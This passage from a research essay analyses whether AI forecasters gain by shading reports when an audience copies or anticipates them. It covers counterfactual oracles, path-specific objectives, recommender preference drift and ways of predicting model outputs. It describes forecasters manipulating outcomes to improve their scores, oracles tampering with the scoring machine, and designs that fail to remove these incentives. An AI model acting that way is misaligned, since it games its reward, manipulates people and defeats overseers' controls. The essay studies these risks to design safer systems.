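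A functional forecaster's incentive does not depend on any of this. Even if it is certain that its algorithm returns 0, it can still calculate what would have followed if the algorithm had returned 1/3. The depositors' copy would also have returned 1/3, and the expected loss would have been 0.222 instead of 0.200. This comparison is based on what depends on the algorithm's result, not on what the forecaster would learn by seeing that result.

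The difference is sharpest when the depositors tell the forecaster which forecast they expect, for example by putting a truthful note in the morning's data. To find a number they can truthfully write, they would show the copy different notes until it reported the number in the note. Given the note "we expect 0", an evidential forecaster would calculate that the chance of a run was 0.2, and would report 0.2. The copy would do the same, so the depositors can't truthfully write 0. The only number they can truthfully write is 1/3, which gives the forecaster an expected loss of 0.222.

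Under the updateless formula, a functional forecaster chooses a whole rule for responding to notes. If the rule is "report 0 whatever the note", the only truthful note is 0 and the expected loss is 0.200. The forecaster then reads that the depositors expected 0, knows that the chance of a run is 0.2, and still reports 0, even though an honest report of 0.2 at that point would have an expected loss of only 0.16.

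Critics find this sort of advice absurd. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill imagines a person who must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will kill her, and taking the right one costs $100. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion cases wrote in a note that she had predicted the person would take the right box, and so put the bomb in the left. Functional theory recommends the left box, because a person whose algorithm chooses left will almost never find a bomb there. MacAskill argues that because the person can see what each box holds, the only sensible choice is to pay the $100. Yudkowsky and Soares defend similar advice in less gruesome cases by arguing that an agent would gladly have bound itself in advance to follow it. That is a reason to build or become such an agent, but the two sides disagree about whether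 it is also a reason to act that way once the bomb is in view.

### Can the result of a calculation be a cause?

Functional decision theory requires more than a correlation between the original and the copy. Yudkowsky and Soares compare an agent and its predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048. If both work, both show 7336, though neither causes the other to. Both displays depend on the same sum, and Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation *subjunctive dependence*. If both calculators also happened to be pink, that would be a coincidence, because choosing a green one instead would not have changed the colour of the other. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020), the peer-reviewed version of the theory, relies on the same notion.

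Arithmetic determines the number that a fixed algorithm returns on fixed data. If the algorithm returns 0, supposing that it returns 1/3 is like supposing that 6288 and 1048 add up to something other than 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody has a satisfactory account of such suppositions, and they call this their theory's main drawback compared with causal theory. Their formula works only if someone supplies a graph showing what depends on the algorithm's result. MacDermott and his co-authors say that nobody can yet explain, even in principle, how an agent could discover that graph by observation and experiment.

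The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the paper for a journal, which rejected it, and later published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He points out that a false mathematical statement implies every statement. If supposing that the algorithm returned 1/3 worked like a supposition in a mathematical proof, it would follow both that the depositors withdrew and that they stayed. If it works in some other way, the agent's probabilities may violate the laws of probability, because the agent would accept the axioms of arithmetic while rejecting something they entail.

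Schwarz also asks what happens to the algorithm's answers to other problems when one answer changes. This objection is especially pressing for a trained neural network. The same weights produce Tuesday's forecast and Wednesday's. Countless alterations to the weights would change Tuesday's forecast to 1/3, and only some of them would leave Wednesday's unchanged. "If the algorithm had returned 1/3 on Tuesday" doesn't specify which alteration to imagine.

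Yudkowsky and Soares consider the problem technical rather than philosophical. They note that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. They add that an agent needs to answer only a narrow range of such questions, mostly about how predictors would have responded. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, argues that every deterministic chooser faces the same difficulty. If a decision procedure is certain to choose b, asking "what if I chose c?" means supposing something impossible, whichever theory the procedure follows.

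Topper is right that functional theory didn't create the problem. Demski and Garrabrant give an example with no predictor. A program must take either $5 or $10. It looks for proofs about what each choice would pay, and takes the $5 if it can prove that the $5 pays more. Given enough time, the program proves that taking the $10 would pay nothing, so it takes the $5. That statement is true only because the program does not take the $10, and a false supposition implies anything. Still, a functional forecaster has more to work out than a causal one, because it has to imagine a different number in one file and also decide which other calculations in the world would have come out differently.

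Schwarz suggests that the agent can avoid impossible suppositions by supposing "I am the kind of agent who chooses A". Agents of that kind could exist, so the supposition doesn't contradict any mathematics. The coin example already works this way. Both algorithms are real programs, each returns its own number without contradiction, and the only question is which one the supervisor installed.

Yudkowsky and Soares considered a similar substitute, in which the agent imagines running a different decision function. They objected that the agent must also imagine its predictors forecasting the substitute rather than the original, and that it still needs to know which predictions would change. This objection is strong when the depositors have an identical system that somebody else built independently, but much weaker when they copy whatever the supervisor installs, because the copying determines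 which number changes.

The same distinction limits another of MacAskill's objections. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one doesn't. Whether the two run the same algorithm depends on what the minus sign means to the foreign calculator's users, so he concludes that there is no deeper fact about which algorithm a physical process is running. Suppose the depositors' program displays the chance that the bank will *survive* the day, and they subtract it from 1. A functional forecaster must decide whether that program counts as running the same algorithm as the forecaster. A researcher can test how the installed algorithm affects the bank run without deciding this, by installing a different one, letting the depositors copy it, and seeing whether their expectation changes.

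In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) bases his comparison of decision theories on physical interventions of this kind. His graph of Newcomb's problem has a node for the decision theory a person follows. Arrows run from this node to the person's choice and to the prediction, but none runs from the choice to the prediction. He then asks which theory would leave people with the most money if a policy-maker could make everyone follow it, for example through education.

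His answer depends on how much the predictor would respond to the change. Let x be the sure sum, z the uncertain one, and Δ the increase in the probability of a two-box prediction when people follow causal rather than evidential theory. If people's beliefs about the problem are accurate and the predictor is good enough for evidential agents to take one box, causal theory does better when Δ is less than x/z, and evidential theory does better when Δ is greater. With the usual sums, x/z is 0.001.

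An evidential agent, by contrast, decides by the *observed* link between choices and predictions, and takes one box when that link exceeds the same 0.001. The two measures can differ widely. A predictor who uses only age and education may have an excellent record, but teaching everyone evidential theory would not change her predictions, so each person it persuaded to take one box would only lose the sure $1,000.

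The effect of a forecasting algorithm can likewise be partial. Suppose the depositors sometimes fail to get the new version and use an old copy that always outputs 1/3. Installing the 0 algorithm then gives a lower expected loss than installing the 1/3 algorithm only if their copy is up to date more than five times in six. Shading the forecast by a smaller amount would lower the expected loss even if their copy were up to date less often. Measuring the effect by degree also avoids the sudden jumps that MacAskill objects to, in which a slightly cruder predictor no longer counts as a version of the agent's algorithm and functional theory's recommendation reverses.

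Sjölander's model therefore supports treating the algorithm as a cause, without assuming impossible arithmetic, as long as the algorithm changes before the prediction. A causal theorist can accept this and still take both boxes, because only the choice is still undecided once the predictor has acted. Schwarz similarly distinguishes the best choice in a given situation from the best rule for an engineer to build into an agent. He adds that the best rule depends on the agent's environment, since someone might set out to punish agents that follow functional decision theory.

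Like the engineer, the supervisor can use physical interventions, without logical ones, to find out how her choice of algorithm would affect the depositors. But the forecaster may follow functional theory when it acts at eight in the morning, whether or not philosophers can make sense of that theory. To analyse the incentives of such systems, MacDermott and his co-authors suggest a practical substitute for functional theory. They compute expected utility given that the agent has a certain *rule*, using ordinary conditional probabilities. This needs only records of which rules went with which outcomes. They think it disagrees with functional theory only in cases that philosophers suspect are badly defined, such as the smoking lesion.

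## What cutting the output's influence removes and what it leaves

A forecast that stays sealed until the bank closes can't help a supervisor who wants a warning in time to act. AI safety researchers have proposed two ways to let people read forecasts without rewarding the forecaster for how those people react. One is to hide a random share of the forecasts and score only those. The other is to score every forecast as if the audience had reacted to a fixed default instead.

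To compare them, suppose the bank now has two groups of depositors. One group uses a copy of the forecaster overnight to anticipate the supervisor's number, as before, and the other waits for the supervisor to publish it at eight. The chance of a run is 0.2 + 0.1q + 0.4 × q-hat, where q is the published number and q-hat is the anticipated one, so a change in the anticipated number has four times the effect of an equal change in the published one.

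If the supervisor publishes and scores every forecast, a causal forecaster treats q-hat as fixed but accounts for the effect of q. It reports 0.375 when the true chance is about 0.388, because a slightly lower number calms some depositors and makes the day's outcome easier to predict. An evidential forecaster also accounts for the link between q and q-hat. It reports 0 when the true chance is 0.2.

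### Scoring only the hidden forecasts

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposed the first method, called a counterfactual oracle, for AI systems that only answer questions ("oracles"). The system commits to an answer, and then a random draw determines whether anyone will see it. Usually people will, and the operators give the system a reward of zero and shut it down before reading the answer. Occasionally the draw "erases" the answer, which means that an automated program stores it where nobody can read it, waits for the event to resolve and scores it.

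For the bank forecaster, let I be 1 on mornings when the draw hides the forecast and 0 on all others. Its loss is then I × (q − y)². Only hidden mornings count, and the forecaster can't tell beforehand which mornings those are, so it does best to report the chance of a run if nobody reads its forecast. On the other mornings the supervisor reads that number, so she learns how likely a run would be if she published nothing.

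*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask an oracle about future risks want its predictions to be self-defeating, because a good warning leads people to prevent the harm. A forecaster that scored well only when its warnings came true would be a poor choice for this job.

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) represents the procedure as two causal graphs. In "read mode", the answer affects the world, but the reward is always zero. In "reward mode", the world affects the reward, but the answer does not affect the world. The system therefore cannot increase its reward in either mode by using its answer to influence the world.

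Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the method on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the predictions, the companies made profits of 25, 24 and so on down to 0. If investors saw them, each company made 70% of its usual profit plus 60% of the predicted one, so a company that would have made 6 made 7.8 after a prediction of 6. The network learned only from hidden predictions, and its error on those fell to zero. Its published predictions were still too low, because publishing a company's usual profit as the prediction raised the actual profit by 30%. A published prediction of 10.5 for the company in the example would have come true, but training on hidden predictions did not steer the network towards such self-consistent predictions.

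Learning is slow with this method. A supervisor who hid 5% of her daily forecasts would get about a dozen scored ones in a year of working days, and she would have to work without a forecast on the days when it was hidden.

Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, restates the procedure in machine learning terms. An erased answer is a training example, chosen at random after the system has answered, and the event supplies the correct label. For safety, Dai requires that the system's output have no causal influence on the label. He adds that people may freely look at the question while they produce the label. The depositors with the copy do that, so they affect the label without seeing the output.

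### Path-specific objectives

The second method needs no hidden forecasts. An AI system pursues its goal while ignoring anything it achieves through one chosen channel. The method grew out of a suggestion by the researcher Chris Olah, which Taylor (2016) helped to formalise in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) extended the idea to agents that take many steps in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*.

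They begin with the *delicate state*, their term for the part of the world that the agent should not use as a tool. A suitable reward for this part is hard to write, and an agent that acted on it deliberately could easily do harm. A person's political beliefs are an example, because few people would trust a company to specify the right ones. A share price is another, since moving it on purpose may be illegal. Depositors' decisions about their savings also fit, because the supervisor may hope for calm but does not want a forecaster that aims for a particular level of withdrawals.

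*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines an *instrumental control incentive* to identify when an agent has a reason to influence the delicate state. Suppose an agent chooses posts for a website and earns a reward for each click. A post can win clicks directly, and it can also change the reader's opinions, which then affect the clicks. To isolate the second effect, imagine that the agent shows its usual post but the reader's opinions are what they would have been after some other post. If this changes the expected number of clicks, the agent has an instrumental control incentive over the reader's opinions.

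In symbols, let U be the agent's utility and X_d the value that X would have if the decision were d. There is a control incentive over X if, under every optimal policy,

E[U with X set to X_d | observations] ≠ E[U | observations].

The left-hand side is a nested counterfactual, one "what if" inside another. We first work out what X would have been under d, then what the utility would have been with that X and the original decision.

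A causal graph gives a quick way to check whether a control incentive over X is possible. The incentive requires a path of arrows from the decision to X and on to the utility. When such a path exists, at least some numerical versions of the graph contain the incentive. The graph cannot show how strong it is. The definition also leaves out side effects, so an agent may change X a great deal without any incentive to do so.

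Farquhar and colleagues remove the path from the objective and leave the environment unchanged. The designer picks a *default action* and estimates the value the delicate state would have had if the agent had taken it. She then scores each possible action as if it had all its other effects but the delicate state had its default value. Under this *path-specific objective*, the agent maximises the expected value of U(a, Z(ā)), where a is the action, ā is the default action and Z(ā) is the value of the delicate state Z under the default. The agent can't change Z(ā), so it has no control incentive over Z.

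In their simplest example, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the path and the agent would have to push him into the river. An ordinary agent pushes him. An agent with a path-specific objective evaluates the short way as if he were still on the path, so it expects no reward from pushing him and takes the long way. If he has already fallen in by accident, the agent takes the short way, because its evaluation starts from where he is now.

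Designers can estimate the default value by simulating how the delicate state would change under a trusted policy, applying a simple rule for how it normally changes, or freezing it at a recorded value. In each case, the estimate must not depend on the action the agent is about to take, because that dependence would bring the incentive back.

### The recommender experiment

Farquhar and colleagues tested all three in a simulated recommendation service that Krueger, Maharaj and Leike built in 2020. The service had 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Small neural networks chose the articles and earned a reward of 1 for each click. Users who clicked came back more often, and all users became slightly more interested in whatever the service showed them. The networks learned by gradient descent for 2,000 steps, and every 10 steps the experimenters also replaced the worst-scoring networks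 with copies of the best.

The experimenters treated users' preferences as the delicate state, but not their loyalty, on the assumption that a service may fairly win loyal users by serving them well. They changed the score that determined which networks to copy and which to replace, and tested three versions. The first calculated the score as if users still had their initial preferences. The second used the preferences users would have had after random recommendations. The third assumed that each user's preference for their favourite topic grew slightly stronger at each step.

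Over 100 runs, all three versions reduced the drift in users' preferences compared with ordinary training. The version with random recommendations did slightly better than the others. Accuracy barely fell, loyalty changed about as much as before, and training took less than 15% longer.

But users' preferences still drifted, even when the service recommended articles at random, because users came to like what they saw. Accurate recommendations sped this up, whatever the network's incentives, by repeatedly showing people the same topics. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that their method is safe only if the delicate state is also *stable*, meaning that an agent with no incentive to change it is unlikely to do harm by accident. They know of no general way to prove that a system is stable.

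### A path-specific score for the bank forecaster

In the bank example, the delicate state Z is what the depositors do. Let the default be to publish nothing, write Z(silence) for what they would do in that case, and let Y(z) be 1 if their doing z leads to a run and 0 otherwise. The forecaster's objective is to minimise

E[(q − Y(Z(silence)))²]
= (q − p)² + p(1 − p), where p = 0.2 + 0.4 × q-hat.

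With the term 0.1q gone, the forecaster gains nothing by calming or alarming the people who read its number. Hiding a random share of the forecasts gives the same p, because the depositors get silence on the mornings when the forecast is hidden. Armstrong and O'Rourke's procedure in effect measures Z(silence) by experiment, provided that the silence itself does not alarm anyone.

The term 0.4 × q-hat is still there because the depositors with the copy made their plans at midnight, and nothing the supervisor publishes or withholds at eight changes those plans. The remaining loss is the same as in the sealed-forecast example.

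| | Every forecast published and scored | Either design |
|---|---|---|
| Causal forecaster reports | 0.375 | 0.333 |
| True chance on scored mornings | 0.388 | 0.333 |
| Evidential or functional forecaster reports | 0 | 0 |
| True chance on scored mornings | 0.200 | 0.200 |

Both designs make the causal forecaster honest about the mornings they score it on. The other two forecasters report 0 with or without these designs.

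The problem remains with a different default, though the numbers change. If the supervisor evaluates each report as if she had published 0.5, then p = 0.25 + 0.4 × q-hat. The causal forecaster reports about 0.417, which would be correct if she had published 0.5. The evidential forecaster reports 0.25 when p is 0.35.

The simulated baselines of Farquhar and colleagues don't help either if they start at the moment of decision. The depositors have already made their plans by eight o'clock, so those plans are part of the situation the forecaster faces, just as the person in the river is part of the ice-cream agent's situation. To remove the remaining term, the supervisor would need a default that also replaced what the depositors had expected. This would cut the algorithm's influence as well as the output's.

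This gap did not arise in the recommender experiment. The experimenters compared whole networks, but they scored every network using the same substituted preferences, such as the initial ones. In the bank, the substituted behaviour differs between algorithms because the depositors copy whichever one the supervisor installs.

### Which forecasters can still gain

Armstrong and O'Rourke's argument depends on one equation. In the notation of the bank example, it is

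P(run | hidden, q) = P(run | hidden).

Their reason is that nobody reads a hidden answer, so the answer cannot affect the event. That justifies the equation if someone *sets* q, as the clerk did when he replaced the number in the sealed file. But the equation can be false if someone *observes* q, because the number may be evidence of which algorithm the depositors copied.

The theory of control incentives relies on the same assumption. *Agent Incentives* assumes that anything the decision does not cause has the same probability under every policy. The anticipated forecast violates this assumption because it depends on the forecaster's policy even though the emitted forecast does not cause it. If the forecaster had a different policy, the depositors' copy would have that policy too.

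The graphical test therefore gives opposite answers for the bank, depending on what counts as the decision. If the decision is the number in the file, no arrow leads from it to the depositors on a hidden morning, so there is no control incentive over them. If the decision is which algorithm to install, a path leads from the algorithm to the anticipated forecast, and then to the depositors, the run and the score. The second use is legitimate because *Agent Incentives* allows the choice of a whole policy to count as the single decision.

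So whether either design removes the incentive depends on what the forecaster allows to vary when it compares two reports. Both designs remove it for a causal forecaster, which holds its algorithm fixed. A functional forecaster still expects a lower loss from reporting 0 than from reporting 1/3, as it did with the sealed file. An evidential forecaster does too, unless it already knows what the depositors expected.

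A developer might try out whole algorithms and keep the one with the lower loss on hidden mornings. If the depositors copy each algorithm, she will find the same difference and keep the one that reports 0, even if it doesn't reason about depositors. Some training procedures compare algorithms in this way.

A variant of the ice-cream example shows what is wrong with choosing algorithms this way. Suppose the person on the path has studied the agent's program and jumps into the river if he learns that it would push him. If the program would push him, the path is always clear, so the agent takes the short way and earns 10, even under the path-specific objective. A program that would never push him earns 1. A designer who chose by score would therefore pick the first program, which never pushes anyone but earns more by frightening the person off the path.

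The causal forecaster can still do harm. Its algorithm affects the depositors, even though the forecaster has no incentive to produce any particular effect. Farquhar and colleagues discuss a related problem, which they credit to Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021). If the delicate state is statistically linked to the agent's reward, the agent may shift that state systematically without any incentive to do so. For example, the articles that a reader finds most interesting may also be the ones that radicalise him.

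Supporters of the oracle design have noticed the gap too. The Alignment Forum post *hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles* concedes that the design fails if the systems reason functionally. Another post, *a note on misunderstanding the boundaries of models*, explains that the safety results still hold within their model, which assumes that each run of the AI gives no weight to the rewards of other runs. A programmer can make that assumption true in the ordinary sense and still leave a link that the model doesn't represent. The equation above seems best read the same way. It is correct about causes, but using it for a forecaster that reasons from correlations is a mistake.

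### Ordinary leaks

Hidden forecasts can also go wrong when no copy is involved, if some forecast reaches the audience before the event and the audience reacts to it.

The simplest is a repeated question. Hudson and Treutlein expect operators to want an answer to every question, so when the system hides an answer, they will probably ask again in other words. Suppose the random draw hides the forecast of a bank run, and the impatient supervisor asks instead how likely the bank is to stay open. She publishes the answer, and depositors react to it. The program then scores the hidden forecast against what happened that day, even though everybody knew what the forecaster thought.

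Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle the question for the same reason. The first oracle may predict that its users will do this after an erasure, and its forecast will then describe a world in which they have read the second oracle's answer. To find out what would happen without either answer, users need to score the first oracle only when both answers stay hidden.

A forecaster that tries to maximise its total score has an even plainer reason to exploit a repeated question. When it answers the second time, its first answer has not yet been scored, and the second answer can lead depositors to act in ways that make the first one right. Because this is ordinary causal influence, a causal forecaster would use it.

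Separate developers can create the same leak without meaning to. Hudson and Treutlein imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts what would happen if nobody saw its own answer but people still saw the other oracle's answer. Each must therefore take into account the other's forecast, which already takes its own into account, and the only stable pairs of forecasts are self-consistent ones.

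In an invented example, the chance of a price rise is 0.2 if nobody publishes a forecast and 0.2 + 0.4q if one company publishes q. Each company hides 5% of its forecasts, independently of the other. A company with the only oracle would forecast 0.2, as intended. With two oracles, there is a 95% chance that people see one company's forecast when the other's is hidden, and two causal forecasters settle on about 0.323. The self-consistent forecast would be 0.333 if the first company had no rival and published every forecast, so the second oracle cancels nearly all the effect of hiding the first one's answers.

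If the companies hid their forecasts on the same days, both oracles would report 0.2 again. Hudson and Treutlein also consider asking an oracle about a world where it does not exist, but people in such a world would want an answer and might build another oracle. Asking about a world where nobody can build one would avoid this problem. However, such a world may be too unlike the real one to be informative, and Hudson and Treutlein do not know how to train a system to predict it.

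Two oracles can also produce the correlational problem. If the two systems in the price example are identical and reason evidentially, each treats its own report as evidence of the other's. Both then report about 0.04, although the true chance on the mornings that count is about 0.22. Each company's published number makes prices easier for the other company's oracle to predict, which lowers the expected loss on a hidden forecast from about 0.219 to 0.200.

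Influence can also escape through the scoring program. In a comment on Dai's post, the researcher Alex Turner objected that a physical machine computes the score, and that a capable system might find a way to tamper with it. Dai had written that a simple, isolated scoring program ruled this out, but he withdrew the claim. He decided that developers would need a system that behaves as if it could not affect the label even when it can.

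A supervisor can look for leaks by tracing what people read and what the machines are connected to, and close the ones she finds. If she withholds every forecast about the bank, including reworded ones and those of other developers, the first two kinds disappear. The depositors with the copy are unaffected, because they never needed a published number. If the rate of runs still changes when she installs a different algorithm, somebody is probably working out its forecasts in advance.

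## How others can know a forecast before it is issued

The depositors in the bank example have an exact copy of the forecaster and never guess wrong. A real audience might have the same weights on different hardware, an account with the same online service, a rough imitation of the system, or only a description of how it works. A forecaster gains less by shading its report when the audience's guesses follow the report less closely.

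### Running the same model

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, but to reproduce its forecast, the depositors also need the data and instructions the supervisor will give it. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that gpt-4o-mini, a small, old OpenAI model, gave distinct answers in about 24% of runs when the researchers repeated a request exactly, and in 57% when they altered it.

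The first figure is surprising, because the researchers had set the model's *temperature* to zero. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at temperature zero it always picks the most likely token, so the same request should produce the same answer. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why it often doesn't. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on how many users' requests a server processes together, which depends on how busy it is. A tiny difference can change which token is most likely, and then the rest of the answer changes too. According to *GYROval* (2026), a paper on measuring the cultural values of language models, Thinking Machines Lab got 80 different answers in 1,000 runs of a large open-weight model at temperature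 zero. When it used arithmetic routines that add in the same order regardless of the number of requests, all 1,000 answers were identical.

The routines that make a server repeat its answers exactly also slow it down. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needed exact repetition cut the server's output by 56%, and the paper suggests this is why live services rarely offer it. A newer method, *CoRun* (2026), produces repeatable answers at speeds 15% to 324% higher than those routines.

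The depositors need only the number, though, and it varies much less than the wording. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (Cao, Du and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-5.4 forecast 50 prediction-market events five times each, starting afresh each time. The standard deviation of the five forecasts averaged 0.041. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (Graham, Harvey and Jha, 2026) had the same model predict how finance chiefs would rate their optimism about the US economy from 0 to 100, running each of 6,075 cases three times. About 96% of the variance was between cases, which leaves a typical spread of roughly three points among repeated answers to the same case. In *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026), a much smaller model was a little less consistent, with its forecasts moving by 0.06 on average between two runs.

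### Asking the service early

If the supervisor uses a commercial service, the depositors can put her question to it the night before, but something relevant may change by morning. For instance, the provider might move the model to different serving software. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) cites a study in which such a move shifted benchmark scores by up to 16.6 points.

Overnight news may matter less than one would expect. In *LLM-SoccerArena*, Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues (2026) collected forecasts from seven models for all 104 matches of the 2026 World Cup before each stage of the tournament, a day before kickoff and two hours before kickoff. Forecasts made without web search changed little. With web search, the average Brier score improved by only 0.0021 over the last day. But an average can hide big changes in a few matches, and there may be more overnight news about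 a troubled bank than about a football team.

People might even be able to anticipate a model's forecast by using another company's model. The seven models' probabilities for the same match had an average correlation of 0.943. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) similarly found that the errors of three older models correlated at 0.77 across 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Part of that correlation is automatic, because the models' errors on each question are measured against the same outcome. For example, two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors.

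### Building an imitation

Depositors without access to the model on the night can train a substitute that takes less compute, using the model's past forecasts or its answers to test questions. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a language model built substitutes for medical risk predictors that it could query but not inspect. The median run took 16 minutes. On average, its substitutes differed from the originals by 0.126 in log-odds (the logarithm of p/(1 − p)), while a human analyst's differed by 0.186. For a forecast near 1/3, a difference of 0.126 is about three percentage points.

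Language models that read news reports are harder to imitate than predictors with a fixed list of inputs. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) tested how well open models could stand in for closed ones on 3,270 yes-or-no questions, without training the open models to imitate the closed ones. The open model's log-odds accounted for a median of 67% of the variation in the closed model's, but the figure ranged from 10% to 85% across pairs. When the researchers deleted sentences from the questions, the changes in one model's answers accounted for a median of only 40% of the variation in the changes in the other's. A stand-in could therefore match the forecaster on ordinary days but fail to predict how it will respond to unusual news.

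It is not clear that a model can predict its own answers better than outsiders can. In *Looking Inward* (2024), models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models trained to predict it. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) found no consistent advantage for self-prediction, and in one comparison a stronger model predicted a weaker one's behaviour better than the weaker one did. In an example from *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B predicted the exam subjects where it would abandon correct answers under pressure. Its predictions correlated with its actual behaviour at 0.20, compared with 0.37 for the average behaviour of other models. None of these tests involved forecasts of events, but the tickle defence would probably not remove a forecaster's incentive to shade if it predicts itself this poorly.

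### Working from the published method

Sometimes people can work out a forecast in advance from a description of the method. Cao and colleagues built a system that first chooses a standard formula for the question and then adjusts the result for news the formula leaves out. One question was whether Apple's shares would close above $300 on 19 May 2026. The formula used only the latest price, $296.71, and the usual size of daily price movements, and it gave a probability of 0.236. The system then lowered the probability because stock-index futures were weak and Apple had repeatedly failed to stay above $300, raised it slightly for good company results, and reported 0.19.

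A trader who knew the formula could have come within five points of that forecast with a calculator. Two other AI research systems gave 0.45 and 0.43 on the same question, so in this case the published method predicted the forecast far better than a rival AI did. The later adjustments are harder to guess, but they are partly predictable. When the same consideration came up in several of GPT-5.4's runs, it moved the forecast in a consistent direction in 86% of cases.

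### Investors who act before a downgrade

People also act on forecasts they expect from human institutions. A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to default. A downgrade can make default more likely by raising the borrower's interest costs, so ratings can be self-fulfilling, like warnings of a bank run.

Binici and Hutchison (2018), in *Do credit rating agencies provide valuable information*, studied the debt of 56 countries from January 2004 to August 2012. They used monthly prices of credit default swaps, which are contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults and so cost more when investors think default is more likely. Agencies often announce that a country is "on watch" before they downgrade it. A downgrade moved swap prices most when the agency had described the country's rating as stable, and least when the country was already on watch. In some cases, the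 estimated effect differed by a factor of eight depending on the country's status. Binici and Hutchison conclude that investors had largely anticipated the downgrades of countries on watch, and had adjusted prices when the agency announced the watch. Finnerty, Miller and Chen (2013), in *The impact of credit rating announcements on credit default swap spreads*, found that investors in the swap market also anticipate changes in companies' ratings, and anticipate downgrades better than upgrades.

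This is good evidence that people act before a forecast comes out, but weaker evidence that they act *because* of the forecast they expect. The bad news that leads an agency to downgrade a country also worries investors directly. The agency itself also gives a public signal when it announces the watch, and there is no such signal for the sealed bank forecast.

Crop forecasts come without such a signal. The US Department of Agriculture publishes monthly estimates of supply and demand, and traders pay attention to them. In *The Impact of Public Information on Commodity Market Performance*, Arnade, Hoffman and Effland (2021) calculated that these estimates bring May corn futures 1.01% closer to the eventual harvest price on average. Balsamo (2026) compared surprises in the reports with movements in corn and soybean prices. The correlation was stronger when he measured price movements from 10:50,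 ten minutes before the release, than from 11:00. Prices had begun to move in the right direction before the figures were public, whether through good guesses or leaks.

### How the gain depends on reliability

A short derivation shows how much a forecaster can gain when the audience guesses imperfectly. Let the *anticipation reliability*, r, be the probability that the audience's guess matches the report. Suppose that otherwise the audience expects the self-consistent forecast, written q*, as it would from an honest forecaster. Let s be r times the slope of the audience's reaction, which is 0.4 in the linear bank example. An evidential forecaster that reports q then puts the chance of a run at

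p = q* + s(q − q*).

Write d for the shift q − q*. Substituting p into the expected Brier loss, q² − 2qp + p, gives

q*(1 − q*) + s(1 − 2q*)d + (1 − 2s)d².

The first term is the loss from reporting q*, the second is the benefit of a more predictable event, and the third is the cost of shifting the report. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best report,

q = q* − s(1 − 2q*) / (2(1 − 2s)),

and the reduction in expected loss compared with reporting q* is

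s²(1 − 2q*)² / (4(1 − 2s)).

Both formulas hold when s is below one half and the best report lies between 0 and 1. If s is above one half, the best report is always 0 or 1. The same results apply to a functional forecaster when r is the probability that the audience runs its algorithm. In the bank example, q* is 1/3 and the numbers are:

| Reliability r | Best report | Chance of a run | Gain in Brier loss |
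|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.0222 |
| 0.9 | 0.119 | 0.256 | 0.0129 |
| 0.5 | 0.278 | 0.322 | 0.00185 |
| 0.1 | 0.326 | 0.333 | 0.00005 |

The first row shows perfect anticipation. A fall in reliability from 1 to 0.9 removes 42% of the gain. When the correlation is weak, the gain is roughly proportional to the square of r, so halving the reliability cuts the gain to about a quarter.

Reliability and slope enter the formula only as a product, so a strong reaction can make up for poor guesses. If the slope were 0.8 and the depositors guessed correctly half the time, the forecaster would again report 0 and gain 0.0222.

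A threshold can preserve even more of the gain. Suppose the chance of a run is 1/3 if the depositors expect 0.32 or more, and 0.10 if they expect less. Even if r is only 0.1, a forecaster that reports 0.31 has a one-in-ten chance of facing the calmer depositors. The chance of a run is then 0.31, so the report is accurate. The gain is 0.0083, about 170 times as large as with the linear reaction. Random errors in the guesses would make the change at the threshold more gradual. If the errors were normally distributed with the standard deviation of 0.041 that Cao and colleagues measured, the reaction would still have a slope of about 2.3 at its steepest point.

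But a threshold far from the honest report can also remove the incentive. The depositors in the earlier example make a run 99.9% likely if they expect a forecast above 0.5, and 10% likely otherwise. Suppose that whenever they guess the forecast wrong, they guess 0.10. Reporting a high number then gives a better expected score only if r exceeds about 0.89.

### From measured correlations to r

The correlation of 0.943 between football forecasts is not an estimate of r, because the models all give strong teams high probabilities using information about team strength that the forecaster also has. The incentive depends on whether a higher report would be accompanied by a higher guess *on the same data*. Chlenski and colleagues show how much this difference can matter. For one pair of models, Llama 3-8B and GPT-4o, the shared variation was 66% over all the questions, but only 42% and 35% when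 they looked separately at questions with the same correct answer.

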